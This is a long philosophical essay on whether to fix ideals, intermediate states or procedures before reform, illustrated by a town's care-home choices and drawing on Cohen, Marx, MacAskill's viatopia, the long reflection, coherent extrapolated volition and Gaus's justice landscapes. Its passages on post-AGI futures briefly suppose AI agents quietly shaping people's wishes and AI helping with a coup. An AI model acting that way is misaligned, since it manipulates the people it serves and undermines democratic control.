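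A step that improves things now can therefore be a mistake if it prevents people from reaching the goal later. Simmons even allows reformers to choose a morally worse policy for a while if the better one would make the goal permanently unreachable. Suppose the town could relieve most of its residents' loneliness this winter by putting a robot in every room, but could only afford to do so by closing its training school for carers. A councillor who only compared this winter with the last would see an improvement. But if the town's aim is a home where residents know the people who look after them, closing the school could make that aim impossible to achieve, because in time nobody would be left to teach the trade.

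Berg gives an example where a simple comparison could mislead in the opposite direction. Scientists have considered seeding the oceans with iron filings to feed plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. Given two otherwise similar societies, most people would choose the one without iron in its oceans. But if the filings turned out to be the best way to stabilize the climate, the society with iron in its oceans would be the right choice.

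Berg relates this to economists' problem of second best. When part of the best arrangement is unavailable, the option that most resembles it may not be the next best. Berg, for example, would rather eat a burrito than a bowl of sauce and cheese if she wanted pasta but had no noodles. Critics of ideal theory conclude that an ideal is a poor guide. Berg replies that people who know why they wanted the pasta, because its flavours go well together, can choose a sensible substitute. People who only compare dishes in pairs may start cooking before checking which ingredients they have.

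Other philosophers think reformers can manage without an ideal. Sen argues that people can rank the options in front of them without knowing the best one, and Gerald Gaus doubts they can see a distant ideal clearly enough to aim at it. Hendrix accepts that the ideal comes first logically but questions whether it should come first in time. He thinks reformers may rely on an implicit picture of a just society and may do better not to spell it out. He draws partly on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that a society's institutions and what its members count as knowledge support each other. If so, theorists should mistrust their own picture of the ideal, because the society they want to reform helped shape it. Hendrix suggests starting with injustices that people already know how to reduce.

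The ideal may also change as reform proceeds. Nili argues in *The moving global Everest* that an ideal for global politics can become more ambitious over time. Policies can have this effect by responding to moral failures that people could recognise without an ideal. Once a care home has ended hunger and bedsores, the people there may start to hope for things its founders never thought of.

Simmons's point about blocked paths still holds after these replies, but applying it takes a lot of knowledge. The councillors can't say that closing the school rules out their goal unless they can predict that the carers' skills will die out and that nobody will be able to revive them. A confident forecaster with an attractive aim could persuade a town to accept misery now for a benefit that never comes. The requirement of moral permissibility is supposed to prevent this, but Hendrix notes that neither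 Rawls nor Simmons defines it very precisely. Berg (2015), in *Studies in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, warns that putting Rawls's principles into practice immediately might be disastrous, and treats the ideal society as an ambitious long-term target.

### Principles that rest on no fact

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Facts and Principles" (2003) that the deepest principles do not depend on facts. As Bertram (2003) summarizes the argument in *Cohen on facts and principles*, people who ground their moral commitments on principles must hold some of those principles independently of how the world is. If people's deepest aims did depend on facts about the technology of their day, they would have good reason to wait for new facts before fixing those aims.

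Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism* (2008), explain the argument with Cohen's example of a promise. A woman believes that people should keep their promises. She believes this because people can safely pursue their projects only when others keep promises. But someone who didn't care about other people's projects could accept this fact and feel no obligation. Asked why the fact supports her principle, she answers that we ought to help people pursue their projects. This second principle doesn't depend on the fact about promises, because she would hold it even if people could pursue their projects without relying on promises.

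The second principle may depend on a different fact, perhaps that people can be happy only if they can pursue their projects. That fact matters to her because she thinks we should promote people's happiness. Cohen gives two reasons why the questions can't go on forever. Few people believe there are infinitely many principles, and someone who could never finish giving her reasons wouldn't know why she holds her principles. The chain also can't end with a fact, since she would still need a principle to explain why that fact matters. It must therefore end with a principle that rests on no fact.

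Cohen argues only that anyone who thinks facts support principles is committed to at least one principle that no fact supports. He doesn't try to show that any such principle is true. Johannsen, in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, adds that the thesis would make every fundamental principle fact-free, but that some fact-free principles might be justified by other principles and so not be fundamental.

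The argument supports setting aims first. If a new invention let people pursue their projects safely without promises, the woman would lose her reason for keeping promises but not her reason for promoting happiness. Some defenders of Cohen think fact-free principles are most useful when what is feasible keeps changing, because planners can return to them each time to work out new rules.

One objection is that a fact can sometimes explain an obligation without a more general principle. Kofman argues in *How Insensitive* (2012) that people can also justify a principle by showing what is valuable in light of the relevant facts. A daughter might say that she must sit with her dying father because he is frightened and keeps asking for her. A philosopher could turn this into the principle "if your father is dying, frightened and asking for you, you should go to him". That principle holds whether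 or not her father is dying, but it only repeats what she has already said. If some values are like this, people may be unable to write them all down in advance, because they recognise them only when they meet the situation.

Constructivists raise a different difficulty. They hold that moral principles get their authority from a suitable procedure for choosing them, rather than from independent moral facts. In Rawls's procedure, the original position, hypothetical people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They know general facts about human life and could not choose without them, so the principles they choose depend on facts and, by Cohen's argument, can't be fundamental.

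Ronzoni and Valentini reply that the chain of reasons may end in a rule of method. A constructivist says that people should act on the principles a certain procedure produces. She trusts the procedure because it is the most appropriate way to justify principles without assuming that independent moral facts exist. She avoids that assumption because nobody has compelling proof for or against it, and because a theorist shouldn't assume more than she can plausibly claim to know. This last rule rests on no fact, as Cohen's argument requires, but it governs how theorists look for principles and doesn't directly govern how people act.

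Cohen answered that the original position already contains a moral commitment, because it treats people as free and equal. Ronzoni and Valentini try to derive equality from ignorance instead of assuming it. They imagine three people who have to live together. One wants a hierarchy, another wants to give ginger-haired people a larger share, and the third believes in equality. None of them can prove the others wrong. If one proposes that everyone obey a dictator, the others have no reason to think the dictator knows better than they do. All they can reasonably do is look for rules that each of them could accept.

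It isn't clear that reason alone gets them this far. The man who wants a hierarchy could admit that he can't prove his view and impose it anyway. Calling him irrational seems to require the premise that he owes the others a justification, which looks like a moral principle about how to treat people. Ronzoni and Valentini say they have only sketched how a rule of method might lead to principles for action, and that Cohen would need a further argument to show that it can't. If they are right, the only thing people can fix independently of the facts may be a way of choosing aims.

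Even if Cohen is right, a fact-free principle may give people little guidance. The council can't work out from "Promote people's happiness" alone whether to buy robots, hire carers or do neither. A principle that depends on fewer facts survives changes in the world better but is less useful on its own. In *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, Rossi (2015) thinks theorists have to choose between principles free of bias from our present understanding of politics and human motivation, and principles that can reliably generate political judgments. He prefers the second kind.

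Cohen didn't think principles had to be useful. *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes his view that political philosophers should ask "not what we should do but what we should think". He distinguished fundamental principles from rules of regulation, which a society adopts in light of the facts and, often, several values at once. A council mostly needs rules of regulation. People also usually discover their principles in reverse order, starting with a specific principle and working back to the more fundamental ones that justify it. The woman in Cohen's example started with promises and reached happiness only because someone kept asking her why.

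### Recipes for the cook-shops of the future

In 1873, in an afterword to the second German edition of *Capital*, Karl Marx declined to write recipes for the "cook-shops of the future". He and his collaborator Friedrich Engels admired early utopian socialists such as Charles Fourier and Robert Owen for exposing existing society's faults, but thought much less of their detailed plans for the next one. Marx's refusal is a useful test case because a large political movement followed his example.

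David Leopold, a political theorist at Oxford whom Liu and Luo interviewed in *On Marxian and Utopian Socialism*, has tried to work out why Marx and Engels refused to draw up plans for a future society. He finds three objections. Plans are undemocratic, because they limit what later people can decide for themselves. They are impossible to get right, because planners would need knowledge of the future that nobody has. They are also unnecessary, because solutions to social problems emerge from the course of history without anyone having to design them.

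The objection that planning the future is undemocratic applies to plans that bind people, but not to plans they can reject. Someone who publishes a design for a socialist town gives later voters one more option. The objection that planners know too little about the future is stronger, but it counts mainly against detailed plans. A rough design can still be useful if people expect to correct it.

The claim that plans are unnecessary depends on Marx's theory of history, and Cohen, who grew up in a communist family, came to think it had done great damage. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he compares the Marxist view of politics to midwifery. On this view, the new society is already growing inside the old one, and revolutionaries only have to help deliver it. A midwife doesn't design the baby, so Marxists saw no need to design socialism. In reply to Marx's joke,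 Cohen said that people who don't write recipes have no reason to expect food they will like.

Cohen thought Marxists had neglected the moral argument for equality for a similar reason. They expected equality to come anyway, because workers would become a united majority and industry would produce so much that nobody would need to fight over shares. By the end of the twentieth century, he believed, the working class had fragmented and the planet's limits had made such abundance impossible. Socialists now had to explain why equality was worth having when it was not inevitable and would require sacrifice. This is good evidence for stating aims early, because people who had relied on a forecast instead of an argument had little case to make when the forecast failed.

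In *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), Cohen complained that socialists also lacked a design. He thought people were generous enough for socialism, but nobody knew how to run an economy on generosity the way markets run one on self-interest. This complaint supports setting values first less than it may seem to. For more than a century, Marx's followers had a durable aim in his principle that people should contribute according to their abilities and receive according to their needs, but they didn't know which institutions would achieve it. Finding out requires facts about prices, incentives and information that the principle doesn't contain.

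Movements with detailed plans haven't clearly done better than those without them. Owen had elaborate plans for New Harmony, the community he founded in Indiana in 1825, and it broke up within about two years. The Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917 without a worked-out design, seized the peasants' grain, then let them sell it, then forced them onto collective farms, all within about twelve years. Civil war and isolation explain some of these reversals, so the lack of a design can't explain all of them. Liu and Luo conclude that Marxian and utopian socialism are compatible in many ways, which leaves socialists free to draw up new plans. They can do so without ignoring Marx's worry about democracy, as long as the people who will live under the plans can change them.

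## The case for fixing only an intermediate state or a procedure

The council could decide less than either camp asks of it. It could leave open what good company in old age is, and resolve only that in ten years the town will still have trained carers, money in reserve and residents who can vote to remove the robots. Or it could settle only who will decide about the robots, and how. Philosophers who defend this approach think people can know what would put them in a good position to choose before they know what to choose.

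### Destinations and generators

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the EA Forum (a discussion site for effective altruists), compares proposals for a good world after advanced AI has reshaped the economy and society. "Destination" visions describe an end state, such as a permanent bargain in which powerful AI systems leave humanity a fixed share of the universe. "Generator" visions describe conditions or processes that should produce good outcomes without committing anyone to particular ones. One example is liberal pluralism, in which communities live by their own values, nobody may impose theirs on others, and anyone may leave.

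Supporters of a destination vision will close off other options to reach the state it describes, because the vision succeeds only if people get there. A generator vision can succeed even in a world its supporters wouldn't recognise, as long as people there can still correct their course.

The distinction between a destination and a generator depends partly on whose perspective one takes. A school is a destination for the people raising money to build it and a generator for the pupils. Choosing a generator also requires some idea of what it should produce. The council wouldn't toss a coin to decide how to care for frail people, even though that procedure commits nobody to an outcome in advance. Each proposal below leaves the final state open and instead fixes a social condition, a minimum, a period of thought or a method of calculation.

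### Viatopia

In an essay for Forethought, the moral philosopher MacAskill says he thinks almost nobody has described what should come after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. He proposes viatopia, an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future is. His analogy is a group of lost hikers who don't know where they should end up but do know they should climb to where they can see the terrain.

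He rejects utopianism, or aiming for an ideal end state, because people since Plato's *Republic* have confidently designed perfect societies that their descendants found appalling. He sees no reason to expect today's designs to do better. This record counts heavily against complete designs but less against their parts. Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) has slaves and travel permits, which few readers now admire, but also a six-hour working day and a good deal of religious toleration.

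The philosopher Karl Popper called the opposite approach piecemeal engineering in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted reformers to fight the most urgent evils instead of pursuing the greatest good, since people agree more easily about evils and can learn from the mistakes of small reforms. The futurist Kevin Kelly later used the word "protopia" for a society that gets a little better all the time. MacAskill sees much to like in this approach, but he thinks it gives people no way to rank many huge problems that arrive together. For example, it doesn't settle whether they should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security first. People who look only at urgent problems may take quick gains and damage their long-term prospects.

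Popper's followers could reply that an irreversible catastrophe is also an urgent evil, so they too would give priority to preventing it. The two approaches often recommend the same policy, but they differ on work that is never urgent. A care home always has another urgent repair, so a manager who fixes the worst problem each month may never set up a residents' council with access to the accounts. Someone aiming at viatopia would set one up anyway, because without it the residents can't direct how the home is run.

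MacAskill describes what a well-placed society needs by adapting Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill's *societal* primary goods benefit a society whatever future its members aim for. He suggests material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low risk of catastrophe.

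He adds a list of conditions for steering well, which he calls provisional. Many futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win out over time, and decisions should help people realise what they value. The structures that secure these conditions should also be hard to overturn.

MacAskill promised further essays on what viatopia would be in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page, which lists articles up to late April 2026, has no second essay under that name, though it includes pieces on world government and an international AI project. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill said that power should be widely spread. He disagrees with some people who worry about human extinction and would rather have one strong actor guide the world through the danger. He argues that any single actor probably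 has mistaken values, even after reflection, and that people who win total power tend to be worse than average and to lose the equals who would argue with them. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of the interview, leaves open whether humans, AIs or future generations should hold power, and when they should make the major decisions.

In the same interview, he describes his "saturation view", on which diversity is valuable in itself and further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. If that view is right, the best future contains a great variety of lives, so a society has a reason other than its own uncertainty to protect variety. But the view is itself a claim about which future is best, and someone who thinks the best future would repeat the single best life as often as possible will reject it.

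### One imperative

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, asked for much less in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He thought older ethics dealt mainly with people near each other in space and time, while modern technology lets people alter the conditions of life for distant generations. He therefore proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

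To apply the imperative, people must know which actions threaten human life in the long run. Jonas wanted this knowledge to come from a comparative study of possible futures, which wouldn't need to predict what will happen. The study's first use would be to help people discover what they value by imagining losing it, since he thought people recognise an evil more readily than a good. When forecasts of a technology's effects conflict and the future of human life is at stake, he gave more weight to the gloomy forecast.

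Jonas thus puts an aim first, then mapping, then the choice of policy. This order avoids the objection that nobody can map without an aim, because mapmakers can use the imperative to decide which dangers to look for. The imperative also leaves future people free to choose among all the ways of living it permits. His use of gloomy forecasts is harder to defend. Nordmann's complaint about treating a mere possibility as a fact applies to fears as well as hopes, and dire forecasts can support opposite policies. For example, a country that closes its nuclear plants for fear of accidents may burn more coal.

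Jonas also used the word "genuine" to require more than survival. He thought it essential that people remain able to take responsibility. A town where machines made every decision would probably fail his test, even if its residents were alive and contented. Anyone who thinks contentment is enough would see nothing wrong with it. Jonas's single imperative therefore specifies less than a utopia would, but it still contains a view of what a human life is for, and Snell thought people can't avoid holding views of that kind.

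### The long reflection

A third proposal, the long reflection, fixes a period in which people would think before doing anything irreversible. The Global Priorities Institute, a former Oxford research centre, defined it as a long period, perhaps tens of thousands of years, in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). People might need it before deciding whether to spread to the stars. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord placed the long reflection after humanity has made itself safe from catastrophe and before it tries to achieve its full potential.

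Supporters of the long reflection have since revised its length. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord says he never meant it as an exact proposal, and dismisses the idea of freezing progress for a thousand years while people sit and think. AI might do the thinking much faster. Stefan Torges, in a November 2026 essay in Forethought's *ForeWord*, recalls that MacAskill spoke in 2018 of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, whereas some people in the field now think weeks or months might be enough.

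Torges thinks the shorter estimates conflate learning with becoming. Learning means getting more accurate beliefs about facts. AI can speed it up enormously, and people could accept its findings much as they now accept a doctor's. Becoming means changing what one values, and he thinks that takes about as long as a human life allows. Suppose an AI simulates a man a million times and tells him that with more reflection he would give up his wish for revenge. He still wants revenge, because he hasn't done that reflection himself.

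Predicting what the man will actually choose wouldn't help either. If the prediction stays true after he hears it, either he would have chosen that way anyway or hearing it made him do so. If he is stubborn enough to defy any prediction, the AI can't tell him anything true about his choice. And if he would forgive if told he will forgive, and take revenge if told he will take revenge, the AI makes his choice for him by choosing which prediction to tell him.

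Torges thinks learning the moral facts would be enough if such facts exist and grasping them is overwhelmingly motivating. Otherwise, he thinks people can finish reflecting in months only by handing their authority to future selves they might find alien. This seems right as an argument against treating a simulated verdict as final, but the verdict can still be good advice. A man who hears that nearly every wiser version of himself regrets revenge has a reason to put it off, as he would if an old friend told him the same. People could use fast simulated reflection to decide which choices to postpone, and slower reflection to make those choices.

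### Fixing a method

Some writers on AI would fix a method for finding values and have a machine carry it out. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed one such method, called coherent extrapolated volition. As *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* explains it, a powerful AI would work out what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to their own ideal of themselves and had "grown up further together". It would then look for where "our wishes cohere rather than interfere".

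The rules deliberately require more agreement for the machine to act than for it to prevent something people would regret. It acts only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. If it finds too little agreement, it should stop in a way everyone can see. In the care home, if 70 of 100 residents would, when better informed, mildly like robots in the shared rooms and 30 would hate them, a machine following these rules would not install the robots. Yudkowsky also meant the method as a first step, to be replaced by whatever humanity would want next. He proposed a "Last Judge" who could veto the result before anything irreversible happened.

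Nick Bostrom named this family of proposals "indirect normativity" in *Superintelligence* (2014). People specify a process for finding a standard of what is good, rather than the standard itself, and leave the work to an AI that can reason better than they can. Extrapolated volition is one such process. Bostrom also considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, even though its makers don't fully know what that is. This instruction doesn't require people to agree, but it fails if there are no moral truths, and if there are, people might hate the result.

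Choosing a method for finding values already requires many of the value judgments the method was supposed to supply. Someone has to decide whether the machine consults only living humans or also animals and digital minds, and the answer could change the outcome completely. They also have to decide which changes of mind count as improvements, which can be hard to tell. If Elster's countrywoman would come to prefer the city after living there, extrapolating her preferences requires deciding whether she would have learned something or merely adapted. The condition about knowledge seems to cover learning, but people who had "grown up further together" might agree only because they had made each other more alike.

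The result is also hard to check, since nobody can compare the machine's extrapolation with a reflection that never took place. In a decentralised version, each person has an AI agent that extrapolates her wishes and bargains with everyone else's agent. This spreads the power to define improvement, but it may leave uncorrected a moral mistake that nearly everyone shares. Each agent could also shape the person's wishes without her noticing.

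### Are the goods neutral?

In a 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*, Thomas Nagel raised a problem for Rawls's primary goods that also applies to the societal version. Rawls wanted a list that doesn't favour any particular view of the good life. Nagel replied that wealth and liberty are much more useful to people who want to pursue individual projects without interference than to people who think a good life is possible only in a community where everyone works together towards shared ideals.

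MacAskill's list similarly favors some ways of life over others. Material abundance and trade suit a society of inventors better than one that prizes simplicity. A religious order may value a vow because it closes off other options, and people who live by inherited tradition may not want institutions that train their children to question it. Low risk of catastrophe comes closest to being neutral, because almost every way of life depends on people surviving.

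Over the following years, Rawls developed the answer that no society has room for every way of life, so a list of primary goods isn't unfair just because the goods are more useful for some ways of life than for others. He also came to describe primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens. This defends the list by basing it on a moral ideal, and a defender of viatopia could do the same.

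She could also argue that the goods are easier to refuse than to acquire, because a rich society can choose to live simply, while a poor one can't become rich just by choosing to. This is a good reply for a single decision, but it is weaker for a way of life that has to last. An order of monks in a wealthy country must persuade each new generation of novices to give up much more than their predecessors did. It is therefore more accurate to describe the goods as useful for most of the aims people now have than as useful for any aim.

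### The goods after a paradigm shift

A change in basic concepts could affect even that more modest claim. "Gains from trade" presupposes separate parties who own different things. If a software agent could split into a thousand copies and merge again, as in Lazar's example, we might not be able to tell whether the copies were trading or one agent was moving its own property. A scholar in Paris in 1300 would very likely have included true worship in any list of what every society needs, but MacAskill's list does not include it.

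Even the meaning of "catastrophe" depends on who matters morally. Some people hold that humanity's role is to produce flourishing AI successors and hand the future over to them. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* leaves these "successionist" visions out of its main comparison because people dispute whether they are positive. A successionist might see the gradual disappearance of human beings as a success, while Jonas would see it as the worst possible failure. Both could sign a statement in favour of low catastrophic risk while disagreeing about whether that disappearance would be a catastrophe.

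Defenders can restate a good in more general words, replacing "material abundance" with something like "the means to do what one decides to do". The general wording would still apply after more changes, but it gives less guidance, for the reason Rossi gave about principles free of facts. Defenders can also treat the list as a provisional target. The conditions for steering matter most here, because people need to notice and correct mistakes under almost any set of concepts. But people also need a standard for judging which arguments are better, and that standard may change with everything else. If it changes gradually, they can use the parts they still trust to examine the parts they doubt. A society that lost all its standards at once could not use what viatopia provides, and other kinds of target would probably not help it either.

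### Protecting a procedure without locking it in

Someone who wants to keep the future open has to stop others from closing it. MacAskill wants stable structures for this reason. In the Wiblin interview, he compares the task to the US Constitutional Convention's, which was to fix a deliberative process that allows experiment while leaving the outcomes open. But a rule against permanent rules seems to be permanent itself.

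One reply is that entrenchment differs from lock-in. A constitution can be hard to amend but not impossible, so people can protect a procedure and still replace it later. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* cautions that a rule that is hard enough to change is locked in for practical purposes, and that the gap between entrenchment and lock-in would plausibly narrow in a world with advanced AI.

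Although the delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 mainly wanted to fix a process, they also included substantive bargains and gave some of them more protection than the process itself. They made most of the text amendable, but barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808 or deprive a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The restriction on slave imports has expired, but the Senate restriction is still in force.

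The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people could prevent irreversible changes for long without unacceptable sacrifices. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices by different people often add up, within a few decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse. To stop this for centuries, a global authority would have to intrude far more than it would to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. A ban on irreversible cultural change would have to cover how people raise children, which languages they speak and what they buy, whereas a ban on launching missiles affects a few governments.

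Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could first remove the great risks without making consequential decisions. Making the world safe might require a global government or new rules for AI and for settling space, the kind of decisions people were supposed to postpone until after reflecting. He also suspects that moral philosophy can't go well when it is cut off from real decisions. People who spent 10,000 years avoiding large choices would have little experience of making them.

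MacAskill describes a partial solution in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*. He starts from a danger he calls lock-in escape velocity, in which a short period of entrenchment gives people the means to arrange a longer one. A ruler who is secure for ten years can spend them making himself secure for a hundred. People might extend a short period of reflection in the same way. Governments that agreed to do nothing irreversible for five years could use the time to design a better agreement for the next fifty. Nobody would then have to write 10,000 years of rules at the start. But tyrants can use the same mechanism, so a great deal depends on who holds power in the first short period.

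### Who must agree

A reader of the essay in Forethought's newsletter objected to its use of "we". The reader wrote that if humanity could hold a productive discussion about where to go, it would have done so already, and that hoping for consensus is itself a form of utopianism.

In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) argues that people must first agree to reflect before making changes that are hard to reverse, and must later act on what the reflection recommends. Arel thinks the consent of AI companies, governments and the general public matters most. The companies may be sympathetic, because several of their leaders signed the 2017 Asilomar principles, which call for planning and care with advanced AI. Most of the public is content once its main needs are met, so a prosperous viatopia might appeal to them without any argument about the distant future.

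The signatures are weak evidence, since signing the principles required no sacrifice, and Arel concedes that the companies may be polishing their image and that competition pushes them the other way. Public contentment solves at most the first half of the problem. People who like viatopia because it makes them comfortable haven't agreed to carry out whatever recommendations it eventually produces, especially if doing so would make them less comfortable.

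MacAskill thinks it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for one country to do so. Any one democracy might turn authoritarian, but five are unlikely to do so at once, and each has an interest in rules that stop the AI from helping with a coup in another. If, for illustration, each of five countries independently had a one-in-five chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that all would do so would be about 1 in 3,000. The chance that at least one would is about two in three, so the coalition must be able to outvote or restrain a member. The risks may not be independent, because the same technology would reach all five countries. The coalition would also be deciding for billions of people outside it.

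Liberal pluralists try to require less agreement, asking people to accept only a right of exit. But somebody must enforce that right against communities that want to trap their members, and nobody can leave the enforcer's jurisdiction. Digital minds make this harder, because a community might build minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives are going. To prevent that, the enforcer would have to control which minds people may create, a power that goes far beyond a minimal framework.

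### A permanent waystation

Another of Forethought's readers asked whether society should aim for viatopia "all the way down" and never give a final answer about how to live. A society would leave viatopia because some grand vision had convinced it, and it might be too ignorant to see how narrow that vision was. Arel discusses a similar idea from Owen Cotton-Barratt, called ongoing reflection. People would deliberate carefully before each important step, for as long as there are steps to take, rather than try to settle everything in one inquiry.

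This removes the awkward question of who declares the reflection over. It also answers part of Stocker's worry, since people would keep making real decisions and learning from them. But supporters of a permanent waystation are making a claim about the destination, because they hold that the best society always remains open to correction. A devout community that believes it already has the truth would reject that claim.

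People also cannot keep every option open. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation that keeps putting off settling them will lose the chance. Many ordinary goods also require commitment, and a parent who treated raising her daughter as a trial would be a bad parent. The permanent version is more plausible if it applies to beliefs and general rules rather than to every act. People can act irreversibly on their best current view while admitting that it may be wrong. The care home could review its policy on robots every two years for as long as it exists, and still promise a dying woman that the carer she knows will stay with her.

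## Whether the future can be foreseen well enough to aim at

MacAskill's lost hikers climb to where they can see more of the terrain. The American philosopher Gerald Gaus also compared reform to crossing mountains, but he doubted that people can see very far from anywhere they are likely to stand. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he argued that people who aim at a distant ideal often pass up fairly certain improvements in favour of a society they can hardly judge. This problem comes from not knowing how the ideal society would work, so better moral arguments wouldn't solve it.

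### A landscape of social worlds

Gaus starts from all the ways a society could arrange its affairs, which he calls social worlds. Someone with a view about justice works out how each world's institutions would operate together, then gives the world a score. She also judges how similar the worlds are in the features she thinks matter to justice, such as how people get jobs. In the mountain picture, the score is a world's height and similarity is the distance between worlds, so two worlds can be close together but differ greatly in height.

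There are far too many worlds to study one at a time. In a later reply to critics, Gaus imagines a society that makes four kinds of decision, about public goods, private goods, incomes and employment, and can leave each to a market, a bureaucracy or a vote. That allows 81 arrangements, and ten kinds of decision would allow 59,049. Hardly anyone could say how people would live if, for instance, the market supplied public goods, officials handed out private goods and voters set incomes.

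The town's options for its care home form a smaller landscape. Suppose the town runs a training school for carers, houses frail residents together and has no team to visit people at night. Some councillors believe the best arrangement would keep the school but let residents live in their own homes, with a night team to help anyone who falls. They score each possible arrangement out of 100, and the council can make one change a year.

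| Arrangement | Changes still needed to reach the ideal | Justice score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared home, with robots in place of the school | 3 | 60 |
| Today: shared home, school, no night team | 2 | 50 |
| Shared home, school and night team | 1 | 45 |
| Own homes and school, no night team | 1 | 30 |
| Ideal: own homes, school and night team | 0 | 100 |

Each step towards the ideal makes things worse at first. If the residents move out before there is a night team, anyone who falls at night will lie on the floor until morning. If the night team comes first, it costs money and has little to do, because the shared home already has night staff. The only change that helps at once is to close the school and buy robots, which takes the town further from the ideal. Gaus calls this conflict between an immediate improvement and a distant ideal "The Choice".

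The conflict arises because the two missing changes are worth much more together than apart. One lowers the score by 20 points by itself and the other lowers it by 5, so if their effects added up, making both would leave the town at 25. It reaches 100 because each change solves the problem with the other. If own homes always added 30 points, the night team always added 20, and closing the school always lost some, the council could reach the ideal by making each improvement as it came up.

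Gaus took the mathematics from Stuart Kauffman, a biologist whose model has N genes, each affected by K others. When K is 0, the landscape is smooth, and an organism can reach the best design through a series of small improvements. When K is N − 1, every gene affects every other, so an organism's fitness is no guide to the fitness of one that differs by a single gene. Between these extremes there are several peaks, and someone who only climbs can get stuck on a low one. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, explains that reformers don't need an ideal on a smooth landscape and would need exact scores for every world on a completely rugged one, so an ideal is a useful guide only on landscapes in between.

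Even there, the ideal helps only people who know where it is. Neufeld and Watson, in *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, explain what Gaus called the neighbourhood constraint: people can judge much more reliably how just a society would be if it closely resembles their own. The councillors can predict fairly well what will happen if they close the school next year. Their score of 100 for the ideal is much less certain, because it assumes the ideal would work. If residents instead became isolated in their own homes, it might score only 20. If *p* is the probability that the ideal works, its expected score is 20 + 80*p*, which beats the available 60 only if *p* is above one half. *p* would have to be higher still to make up for the bad year on the way.

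The council could make this calculation if it knew *p*. Gaus thinks people mostly have useful probabilities only for worlds close to their own, and must rely on hunches and hopes for the rest. He also expects them to revise the ideal as they approach it, because they will learn how its parts work.

### Comparing options without an ideal

Amartya Sen thinks reformers can tell which of two options is better without knowing what the ideal would be. A surveyor finds out which of two mountains is higher by measuring both, and knowing that Everest is higher than either doesn't help her. In the same way, the council can tell that a home that ties confused residents to their beds is worse than one that doesn't, without a theory of the perfect home.

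Sen also argues that knowing the ideal wouldn't be enough to rank the alternatives. Suppose residents of the perfect home are completely safe and can come and go as they like. One real home locks its doors and has few accidents, while another leaves them open and has more. A description of the perfect home doesn't show whether the locked doors or the extra accidents are worse. The council has to decide how much safety matters compared with freedom, and then it can compare the two homes directly.

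In *Ideal Theory as Faith* (2022), Ben Jones accepts that fine distinctions about perfect justice matter little and suggests that reformers could aim at any of several very good societies. But he thinks Sen goes too far in treating knowledge of the ideal as useless because, as Simmons also argued, a gain now can rule out a greater one later. The council would make this mistake if it closed the school because 60 is more than 50, when it could have reached 100.

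Someone who agrees with Sen can avoid this mistake by comparing whole courses of action. Over five years, closing the school gives the town 60 points a year, or 300 in all. Setting up the night team first and then moving the residents gives 45 in the first year and 100 in each of the other four, or 445. This comparison favours keeping the school. It requires a forecast of what will happen after the second change, but nobody has to know that 100 is the best possible score. Simmons needs the same forecast to know which steps keep the ideal achievable. How far ahead people can forecast therefore matters more than whether they use an ideal or comparisons to guide their choices.

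### Whether people have to choose

Räikkä (2017), in *Gaus on Ideal Justice*, thinks people can often avoid the Choice by trying to remove a social evil while dealing with it as well as possible in the meantime. In one of his examples, a school principal sets up one committee to end bullying and another to handle the cases that still occur. Neither achieves anything because she runs out of money after a few meetings, but with more money both could have succeeded. In another example, one group campaigns to criminalise a sect's mistreatment of children while a second helps the children and persuades the sect to change some of its practices. News of the second group's success weakens public support for a ban. Räikkä says the groups should have coordinated their efforts.

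These solutions are harder than Räikkä suggests. A principal who can't get more money still has to choose, and coordination may not stop the public from losing interest once the children are better off. Räikkä also worries that better conditions in refugee camps could reduce the pressure to stop confining refugees there. He leaves open whether people can also avoid the Choice when they pursue large social ideals.

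His approach offers the town a way to avoid its losses, which come from making one change at a time. The council could move five residents into their own homes with a small night team and keep the shared home for everyone else. That would give it some evidence about the ideal at low cost. The evidence would be incomplete, because a team that can reach five houses in time may not reach forty.

Neufeld and Watson argue that Rawls's followers don't face the Choice, or at least that Gaus needs a further argument to show that they do. In their view, citizens naturally develop ideas of a fully just society as they address injustices close to home. This is a plausible account of where ideals come from, but a local remedy, such as closing the school to relieve loneliness, may not bring the ideal closer.

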